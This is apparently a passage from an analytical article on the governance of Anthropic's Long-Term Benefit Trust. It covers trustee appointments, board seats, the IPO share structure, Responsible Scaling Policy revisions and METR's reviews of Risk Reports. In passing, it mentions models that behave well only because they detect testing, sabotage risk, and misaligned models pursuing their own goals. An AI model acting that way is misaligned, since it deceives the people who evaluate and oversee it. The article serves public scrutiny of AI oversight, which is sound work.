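Fontaine and Cuéllar made the trust more prominent. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress, and had spent four years on a board that advises the Pentagon. Cuéllar was a former justice of California's Supreme Court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had also co-led a California state working group on advanced AI.

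Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for his research on banks. Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology.

Stubbs and Bernanke raise small questions about independence, though neither has a known financial interest in Anthropic. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that Stubbs had helped obtain AI models, including Claude, for Harvard's largest faculty. He left that advisory job less than three weeks before joining the trust, and he still sits on the faculty's generative AI committee. Bernanke will contribute to Anthropic's economic research as well as oversee the company. This should help him understand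 what Anthropic knows about AI and jobs, but he may find it harder to criticize a research team he works with.

### Does the Trust need a safety researcher?

There is a good case for choosing trustees with such varied careers. The trustees mainly choose directors and advise the company, so they need to judge people and institutions as well as test results. Anthropic already employs many people who understand its models, but few who have run a central bank during a crisis or sat on a state's highest court. Commenting on Cuéllar's appointment, Shah said the Trust needed leaders who understood how AI was affecting competition between countries.

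The newer trustees can also help with some safety questions. In 2023 Anthropic said the Trust could, for example, make sure that managers had reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks and to protect them against theft by foreign governments, rather than putting speed to market first. Fontaine is well placed to ask about foreign governments. Stubbs is used to working out whether a measurement supports a surprising claim, and he has written about how hard it is to repeat research when an AI model gives different answers to the same question.

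Even so, a physicist would need time to learn how AI evaluations go wrong. A model may behave well because it can tell it is being tested, or a developer may underestimate a model because testers gave it poor tools. Christiano had worked on such problems for years. Someone without that background can ask Anthropic's staff to explain a result, but may not notice when the explanation leaves out an obvious experiment.

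Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, states that the Trust's trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company listed the same four fields in 2023. The description no longer matches the membership very well on AI safety, because none of Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs has made a career in it, though together they cover the other three fields.

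Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems a fair description of its members' careers, but it may not describe how they behave, because a trustee can care a great deal about catastrophic risk without having studied it professionally.

The Trust lost its technical expertise when Christiano left in April 2024, before the recent appointments, and it has had no safety researcher for more than two and a half years. He served for only about seven months, while the Trust's power over the board was still limited. The change is therefore smaller than comparing the first and latest lists of trustees suggests, though it has lasted a long time. Christiano now does similar work on OpenAI's committee.

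The trustees could make up for some of the loss without filling the fifth seat. Their right to request resources might let them ask for an independent technical adviser, if Anthropic accepted the request as reasonable. No such adviser has been announced. Appointing a new trustee with the right background would be simpler, and that person would have a vote.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

In August 2026, Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. He had been a trustee for a little over six months. Anthropic said the Trust would choose his successor under its normal process.

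He does not seem to have joined the Trust as a step towards this job. When he became a trustee in January, he had already announced plans to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to run two academic programmes. His plans must have changed after that. His new work has little to do with deciding whether a model is safe to release. He gave up his seat instead of doing both jobs.

His move still weakens the claim that trustees are independent of management. Trustees cannot own shares while they serve, but Cuéllar went straight into a senior job at Anthropic that presumably pays far more than the Trust does and may come with shares. Any trustee who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it, even if nobody ever mentions one. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect how this affects the trustee's behavior.

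The timing makes this worse, since he presumably discussed the job while he was still a trustee. Anthropic said he had "stepped down from the Trust to join the company", but its announcement doesn't give the date the talks began or mention whether he stayed out of the Trust's business in the meantime. In the two months before he left, the trustees chose Bernanke, and Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the fifth during his time as a trustee. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him in either case.

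He appears to have joined the company without a waiting period. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention one, and The Harvard Crimson reports that he left the Trust and joined the company in August. Anthropic had not yet published the trust agreement at the time, so outsiders couldn't check whether it required one.

Waiting periods are common where one side is supposed to check the other. In the United States, for example, an accounting firm may not audit a company if the company's chief financial officer worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar rule for trustees might discourage good candidates, who already have to give up any financial interest in Anthropic, and it would have kept Cuéllar out of a job for which he was well qualified. But a year's delay would make the prospect of a job much less tempting, and it would be easier to defend than asking the public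 to trust each trustee's character.

OpenAI had a similar case in 2025, when Fidji Simo moved from its board into management. She had not served on the Safety and Security Committee, whereas Cuéllar belonged to the body that Anthropic presents as its main check on commercial pressure. His resignation reduced the Trust from four members to three, and he was the only one of the four who had helped write recommendations for regulating advanced AI.

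## How has the Trust used its power over Anthropic's board?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has chosen four of Anthropic's directors since 2023, and nobody has reported that it has removed one. The directors it chose held a majority of the board for only about five weeks, in April and May 2026. Then one of them resigned, and no successor was publicly known by early December.

### What Class T stock does

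The Trust elects directors through the Class T shares it has held since 2023. These shares carry no claim on profits and no vote on most company business, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

Anthropic gave the Trust this power in steps. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, wrote in 2023 that the Trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company raised enough money. Anthropic set a limit of four years for the Trust to reach a majority. The company's charter, its founding legal document, set earlier dates. The website AI Lab Watch, which got a copy from the State of Delaware in 2024, reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the second seat was due in July 2024 and the third that November.

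Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of some major decisions. Anthropic had to give it five days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares carrying half the votes. In an October 2026 LessWrong post describing the charter, loops adds that the company must also tell the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else. The notice rule only gives the Trust time to act, although Bilanz reported that the Trust can stop company decisions. To block a transfer, the trustees would presumably have to work through the directors they elect, so the notice is much more useful when those directors have a majority.

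### Seats available and seats filled

| Date | What changed | Board seats | Seats the Trust could fill | Directors it had chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First seat due | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joined | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| July 2024 | Second seat due | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Third seat due | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joined | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Trust gained a fourth seat; Chris Liddell joined | 7 | 4 | 3 |
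| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joined | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Since May 2026 | Kreps resigned | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The Trust has rarely filled all the board seats it could. Based on month-end counts from September 2023 to November 2026, the seats it could fill totaled 103 seat-months. For 42 of those, or about 41%, the seat had no director chosen by the Trust.

Some of those seats were occupied. From May 2025 until the board grew in February 2026, it had five seats, held by Kreps, Hastings, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Stockholders could elect only two of the five directors, so Razavi or one of the Amodeis must have held a seat that the Trust could have filled. It was probably Daniela, because Razavi represented investors and Dario was chief executive. The trustees either decided to keep a co-founder in one of their seats or didn't get round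 to replacing her. Nobody had to leave when the board grew, because it then had room for her in a seat belonging to ordinary shareholders.

The gap was widest, at two seats out of three, from November 2024 to May 2025. The Trust had only three members at the time, which may well explain the delay, though the trustees have not said so. AI Lab Watch asked why the first appointment came about eight months late and how the trustees chose Kreps, but found no answer in the charter.

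The trustees could have elected a majority of the board at any time from November 2024, but they left a seat unfilled and had no majority for 17 months. The other directors knew about this right, so it may have influenced the board even while unused. However, a threat is more effective if people can carry it out quickly. If a serious dispute over safety had arisen in that time, the trustees would first have had to find someone to appoint.

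### Whom the Trust chose

Kreps was co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data software company. When he joined, Luke Muehlhauser left the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had funded much of the research on AI risk. Muehlhauser had not held a Trust seat, but the two changes left the board with a software executive in place of a director from the AI safety world.

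The later appointments followed the same pattern. Hastings co-founded Netflix and is now Anthropic's lead independent director, the senior board member from outside management. Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*. Narasimhan runs the Swiss drug company Novartis.

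Anthropic didn't say in its notice about Liddell who had appointed him, but loops concluded by elimination that the Trust must have. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it said that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. This supports loops's conclusion, because the simplest way to reach four of the seven directors is to count Liddell.

In the same announcement, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said the trustees' role was to appoint directors who would ensure that Anthropic balanced its commitment to stockholders with its public mission. People who have run large companies are a sensible choice for that job because they know how management presents bad news, and their careers and reputations don't depend on Anthropic.

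None of the four had worked in AI safety, though, and no current trustee has either. Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher, probably knows more than anyone else on the board about how Anthropic's models work, but he is also the executive the others are supposed to oversee. An outside director who doubts one of his technical claims has to rely on Anthropic's staff or hire an adviser.

### The empty seat and the tie-break

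Kreps resigned in May 2026, five weeks after Narasimhan joined. The post by loops suggests that the likely reason was a conflict of interest, but this is a guess. The seat was still vacant in late October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares.

The vacancy left six directors. The Trust had chosen Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, but not Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei or Razavi. Under the charter that loops described, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. If the board had split three to three between these groups, the side of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have won. This could have happened even in a vote on a change he had proposed to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

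Dario Amodei could hardly have broken a tie over his own dismissal, given the obvious conflict of interest. He would normally have kept his job anyway, because a tied motion usually fails. To dismiss him, the Trust's three directors would have needed to persuade his sister or Razavi.

There is no sign that the board has ever divided this way, and directors don't necessarily vote with whoever appointed them. Razavi might side with the Trust's appointees in a dispute over a reckless release, and Hastings might side with management. Still, Anthropic lacked the Trust-appointed majority it had announced in April during the months before its stock market listing. loops thought the trustees "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

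Turnover among the trustees that summer and autumn may have slowed the search. A stock market listing also makes directors harder to recruit, because they take on more legal risk and have to disclose more about their finances.

### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose existence became public with the October filing. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, named Narasimhan and Liddell as its members but did not describe its duties. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires the board to approve changes to the policy, so the committee probably examines safety matters first and advises the other directors. Nobody has reported that it can halt a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can.

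It appears formally independent, since neither member works for Anthropic and the trustees can remove them if they become too close to management. However, directors, unlike trustees, may own Anthropic shares.

Narasimhan, a physician and scientist, has experience relevant to AI safety. According to Anthropic, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. A drug company must decide whether its trials justify giving a product to millions of people, and then look for rare harms. He has also worked on programmes against HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, so he should be able to follow discussions about whether a model could help someone spread a disease.

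The comparison with medicine is imperfect. A drug company must convince an outside regulator before it can sell a new drug, while Anthropic decides for itself whether to release a model. AI models, unlike medicines, can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell has a background that would prepare him to spot a model that behaves well only for this reason, but OpenAI's committee has Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who are equipped to do so.

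Liddell has experience with financial controls and in government. He has seen how large organizations measure and report risk and how the White House makes decisions under pressure, and both would help in a crisis.

The committee's most obvious weakness is that its members are new to the board and may have little time for committee work. Liddell had been a director for about eight months when the filing appeared, and Narasimhan for six. Narasimhan also runs one of the world's largest drug companies and sits on the boards of a university and a trade association. With only two members, the committee has no majority when they disagree, and if one is absent, only one director is left to review what management presents. Putting a safety researcher in Kreps's old seat and on this committee would help with both the lack of time and the committee's small size.

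### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors bought about 1.1 billion shares at $83 each. The Trust still has the right to elect four of the seven directors, but the listing changed who elects the other three.

Previously, ordinary shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and investors who held preferred shares, which carry extra rights, elected Razavi. Now a single shareholder vote fills all three seats. A new Class F share, held by a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of that vote. The founders can therefore decide all three seats (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so they have in effect gained the one that investors controlled.

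*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the founders' share works. Issuing more stock can't dilute it. The founders can sell or give away nearly all their other shares and still keep its votes, which matters because each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

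Public shareholders have very little say as a result. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic at the listing, have even less, because their shares carry no vote on general matters. This should reassure anyone who worries that investors will push Anthropic to release models too early. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much for the company in 2022 that, in Gadinis's view, directors who distrusted him would have breached their duties by refusing. Anthropic's directors are allowed to consider the public as well as the price, and a hostile buyer would also have to get past the founders and the Trust.

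凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a rule that limits the Trust's power over one of its four board seats. When the trustees appoint this "designated" director, or remove one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and let Anthropic's employees decide by a vote. Anthropic is also giving non-founder employees a new kind of share, Class E, which lets them vote only on certain matters, presumably including these appointments and removals.

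The Trust can fill three seats as it likes, which isn't enough to outvote the founders' three directors. A fourth would give it a majority, but to fill that seat it needs either the committee's approval or the employees' support.

Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors to choose board candidates, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust controls the board, and that the company is using the exemption to put Amodei on the committee. The Trust's power therefore makes it legal for a founder to help contest the Trust's choice.

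If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was hiding test results from the board and that the designated director was protecting him, they could try to replace that director. The nominating committee, which includes Amodei's sister, could refuse and put the matter to a staff vote. She might stay out of the decision, and the committee might approve the change. But if the staff did vote, many of them would own shares whose value depended partly on keeping Amodei as chief executive.

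Anthropic has given its employees a formal say over one director. OpenAI had no such rule in 2023, when its staff revolted over Sam Altman's removal and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A vote may be better than a mass threat to resign, because it has rules and a result that both sides can accept. It could also protect the company from a careless or captured Trust. But trustees are less likely to act if they expect to lose the vote.

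### Is the Trust powerless?

In 2024 AI Lab Watch argued that the Trust might have no real power, because Anthropic's stockholders could apparently change or abolish it and the company had not published the details. The lawyers who designed it had described three ways to amend it:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority.
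- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Morley and colleagues called the stockholders' power a "failsafe" against the trustees, and said the required supermajority would grow as AI became more powerful. They saw the Trust as a modest experiment and wanted a way to fix it if it went wrong. AI Lab Watch objected that trustees may avoid displeasing stockholders who can take away their powers. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how hard it is for stockholders to use the failsafe.

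Under Anthropic's charter, changing the Trust's rights required, until November 2025, either 75% of all votes or separate majorities of the founders' shares, the earliest investors' shares and the other voting preferred shares. After that, it required either 85% of all votes or the support of 75% of the founders' shares, 75% of the later investors' shares and half of the earliest investors' shares. The founders could therefore block the second route alone.

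At least 75% of the board also had to agree to amend the charter in this way. On a board of seven that meant six directors, so any two of the Trust's appointees could block the change. AI Lab Watch regarded this as strong protection once the Trust had filled its seats, which made the slow appointments matter more. But it warned that the trust agreement, which was still secret, might contain an easier way to bypass the trustees.

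AI Lab Watch also thought that the stockholders' right to enforce the Trust could give them a simple way to subvert it. This worry seems overstated, because a court would normally hold the trustees to the existing terms, not let the stockholders rewrite them. But those terms require the trustees to combine profit with the mission, so a stockholder might sue them for neglecting profit.

In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but that investors had the power to terminate the Trust, which Fortune called a "kill switch". The listing probably weakened that power. Public shareholders have only 49.9% of the general vote, so if the supermajority needed to terminate the Trust is counted in the same way, they can't reach it without the founders. Critics in 2024 worried mainly about investors, but the founders and employees are now best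 placed to resist the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that those two groups together can overrule it.

Several of the original doubts about the Trust now have answers. The Trust does elect directors, and for a few weeks the directors it had elected were a majority of the board, so the strongest criticism, that it would have no power at all, was wrong. Amazon and Google can't vote in general shareholder decisions. Anthropic has also published the trust agreement, as its critics had asked, although it waited until it had to prepare for a stock market listing.

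But the critics were right that unpublished details could matter a great deal. The lawyers' 2023 summary described a body that would elect a majority of the board, and did not mention a fourth seat that employees might decide. The prospectus says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, but the rule for the designated seat is an important exception.

The founders' power is also meant to end once too few of them remain. Their special share will then disappear, and the public's shares will decide the three seats. KSL reports that the board will also divide at that point into three groups with three-year terms, which companies often use to slow down a takeover. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. Until then, the Trust can appoint and remove most of the board in ordinary circumstances, but it has never publicly tried to do so against the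 founders' wishes.

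## Did the changes alter the review of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and no director or trustee is known to have objected to any of them. All eight revisions took effect while only three of the Trust's five seats were filled. The best-documented criticism of how Anthropic applies the policy has come from METR, the nonprofit evaluator.

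### Who approves, and who only advises

When Anthropic launched the policy in 2023, it said the board had formally approved it and would have to approve any change "following consultations with" the Trust. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board approves changes "in consultation with the LTBT", meaning the Trust. The newer wording no longer specifies that consultation comes before the vote, but this is probably just a difference in drafting.

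Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to ask how Anthropic would resolve disagreements among management, the board and the Trust. The board makes the final decision on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Other parts of the directors' and trustees' role have changed more. Under version 1, the board approved Anthropic's safety tests in advance. Anthropic ended this in version 2.0, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. That is a fair reason, but directors lost a chance to learn how the tests worked before seeing the results.

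Under version 2, the trustees received reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before Anthropic released it. Now they see a Risk Report only after management has approved it. The change logs for versions 3.1 to 3.4 don't list this change, so it probably came with the rewrite in version 3.0. A trustee who reads a worrying report may therefore have missed the chance to object before the decision, unless the subject came up in an earlier briefing.

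Version 3.2 restored some of the trustees' oversight. They now receive regular briefings and can ask for an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. They must also approve the reviewers, while the board is only consulted. This suits a Trust without a safety researcher, because its members can call in people who know how test results can be misleading. Reviewers need relevant expertise and reasons to be candid, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

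Directors and trustees may still finish reading the report before the reviewer does, because the reviewer gets it within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the reviewer finish first and may later require this.

Anthropic also updates the board every quarter on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it.

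### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 1 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic used the term for the safeguards themselves and relaxed many of the detailed rules. For example, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards under version 1, but only prompted more testing and faster preparation under version 2.0.

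Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. Directors can recognize a failed test more easily than a weak argument, but the new approach is more flexible, and a fixed test can miss a new danger.

Anthropic admitted to several lapses under version 1 besides the late tests. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, so they could have underestimated the model's abilities. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to show the required safety margin, meaning that a model with six times the effective computing power would still be below the threshold. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

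Anthropic then dropped the sixfold margin because it thought the science of testing couldn't support such a precise figure. It was probably right about the science, but a company that has just broken a rule is poorly placed to decide alone that the rule was bad. The trustees' advice would have been most useful on this kind of change.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for AI research and development in two. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.

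Version 2.2 changed only a footnote, but the change reduced the protection Anthropic had to provide against model theft. The ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that widespread access to an unguarded model was more likely to come from people tricking it into ignoring its safeguards than from theft.

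The reasoning is plausible, but the timing gives reason for suspicion. Version 2.2 made the security standard easier to meet. It took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic had to meet the standard later that month, when it released its first models with ASL-3 safeguards. Nobody has disclosed whether a director or trustee asked about this.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that general promise with Risk Reports and public goals.

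In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two cases. It will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a dangerously capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

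GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It welcomed the Risk Reports, although they "still largely rely on self-reporting", and feared that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own promises. GovAI's argument for honesty is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's directors should have accepted the constraints. Deciding that is part of an independent board's job.

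Anthropic's models were also nearing one of the old thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI R&D thresholds, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

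Anthropic may not have rewritten the policy to escape this duty, since on the same day it voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered much of the same material. Still, a sceptical trustee would have wanted to know why Anthropic had to drop the general promise just as it was becoming harder to keep.

### Four more versions in 14 weeks

Versions 3.1 to 3.4 of the policy took effect between 2 April and 8 July 2026, and two of them changed the definition of the AI R&D threshold. A model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

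In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that "twice as fast" refers to improvement in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. A doubled rate means two years' normal progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally have the same effect as multiplying computing power by nine in a year, the doubled rate would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9). Version 3.1 also confirmed that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought it should.

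Version 3.3 of the policy came a month after the trustees gained their powers over outside reviewers. It revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which now applies to models that could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. It also changed the rules for publishing analyses of individual models between Risk Reports.

Version 3.4 revisited the AI R&D threshold, which is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself ever more quickly. The company acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if progress would have slowed for other reasons and AI tools only kept it at the usual pace, even if it would have been much slower without them.

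That explanation makes sense, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach while Anthropic's models were approaching it. A reviewer would need to understand how the company measures progress, and what might slow it down, to judge whether the change was a correction or a concession.

Anthropic also reduced the number of people who see an unredacted Risk Report. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read one. Now Anthropic must give access to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic was growing and had more secrets to protect. But it relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare that version with the unredacted one.

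The other changes in version 3.4 were mostly procedural. Anthropic must disclose, at least in general terms, when it has redacted a public Risk Report. Each report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Outside reviewers may divide a report among themselves if together they cover all of it.

### Who was in post

The table shows who could have reviewed each version on the day it took effect and how many calendar months earlier each person had joined. It omits Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who were directors throughout.

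| Version | Took effect | Trustees (months served) | Empty Trust seats | Other directors (months served) | Empty board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson, Christiano, Matheny (all new) | 0 | Muehlhauser (already in post) | 1 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson (13 each) | 2 | Kreps (5) | 1 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson (18 each) | 2 | Kreps (10) | 1 |
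| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson (20 each) | 2 | Kreps (12) | 1 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Shah (29), Fontaine (8), Cuéllar (1) | 2 | Kreps (21), Hastings (9), Liddell (under 1) | 1 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Shah (31), Fontaine (10), Cuéllar (3) | 2 | Kreps (23), Hastings (11), Liddell (2) | 1 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Shah (31), Fontaine (10), Cuéllar (3) | 2 | Kreps (23), Hastings (11), Liddell (2), Narasimhan (under 1) | 0 |
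| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Shah (32), Fontaine (11), Cuéllar (4) | 2 | Hastings (12), Liddell (3), Narasimhan (1) | 1 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Shah (34), Fontaine (13), Cuéllar (6) | 2 | Hastings (14), Liddell (5), Narasimhan (3) | 1 |

Kreps resigned around the time of version 3.3, probably a few days before it took effect.

Anthropic had four or five trustees for well over a third of the period from September 2023 to November 2026, but only three each time it revised the policy. This is probably a coincidence, since the company changes the policy when its models or tests require it. But it meant that three people with demanding careers elsewhere, none of them an AI safety researcher, had to advise on each revision of a technical document.

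The trustees lost the most experience before version 3.0. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had left the month before, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had just joined, so Neil Buddy Shah was the only trustee who had been there for an earlier revision. A rewrite of that size takes months to prepare, so Anthropic may well have consulted Bahl and Robinson while they were still trustees, in which case they advised on a policy they would not oversee.

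Version 3.4 took effect the day before Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke was joining the Trust. Waiting for him would have added a fourth trustee's opinion, but it probably wouldn't have been an informed one so soon after he joined.

Version 3.2 is the only version that took effect with every board seat full and a majority of directors chosen by the Trust. It is also the version that gave the Trust new powers, but the majority may not be the reason. Vas Narasimhan had completed that majority only shortly before, and Anthropic had probably started drafting the change by then. Perhaps the trustees asked for the powers themselves, which they could have done without a majority.

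### Votes and objections

A recorded vote would show that directors took responsibility for a revision and how many supported it. A recorded objection would be more informative because it would show that someone had examined the revision and found a problem with it, even if the board adopted it.

Anthropic said in 2023 that its board had formally approved version 1, but did not give a vote count. For later versions, outsiders have to infer approval from the rule that requires it. The company has published no minutes and no written advice from the Trust, and no trustee has publicly questioned a revision.

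This silence is weak evidence that nobody objected. Anthropic, like OpenAI, doesn't publish drafts of its safety policies, so outsiders wouldn't know if a trustee had persuaded the company to drop a bad clause.

About once a year, Anthropic must also hire an outside party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Such a review could establish that the board voted and the Trust was consulted, but assessing the quality of the Trust's advice is outside its scope. Anthropic could reveal more about whether the changes altered the policy's review by publishing the board's vote and a short summary of the trustees' advice with each new version of the policy.

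### METR's objections

METR has published its disagreements with Anthropic, but it reviewed the company's Risk Reports, which apply the policy, and not the changes to the policy itself. In May 2026 METR (2026) published two versions of a review of the February report, which had argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report, so the objection seems to have had some effect.

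Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted another disclosure, that filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic has not said when it told the directors or trustees.

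The trustees could have asked for an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they hadn't, and said that in their place he would at least ask for one next time. METR examined parts of the report anyway. Since version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, so the trustees may have approved METR, but there is no public confirmation.

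Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's first review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Still, the power to veto a review is hard to reconcile with the policy, which lets full outside reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. Anthropic did not have to meet that standard in August, because it had concluded that none of the models in the report had crossed the AI R&D threshold. METR expected better terms in future.

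### How fast was Anthropic's research accelerating?

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had much deeper access. Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and let the evaluators interview researchers (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

The evaluators could also compare the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

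METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. So the public report was misleading about how close the judgement was, although its conclusion may have been correct.

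On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of the pace of research in October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. The main public evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions put that figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

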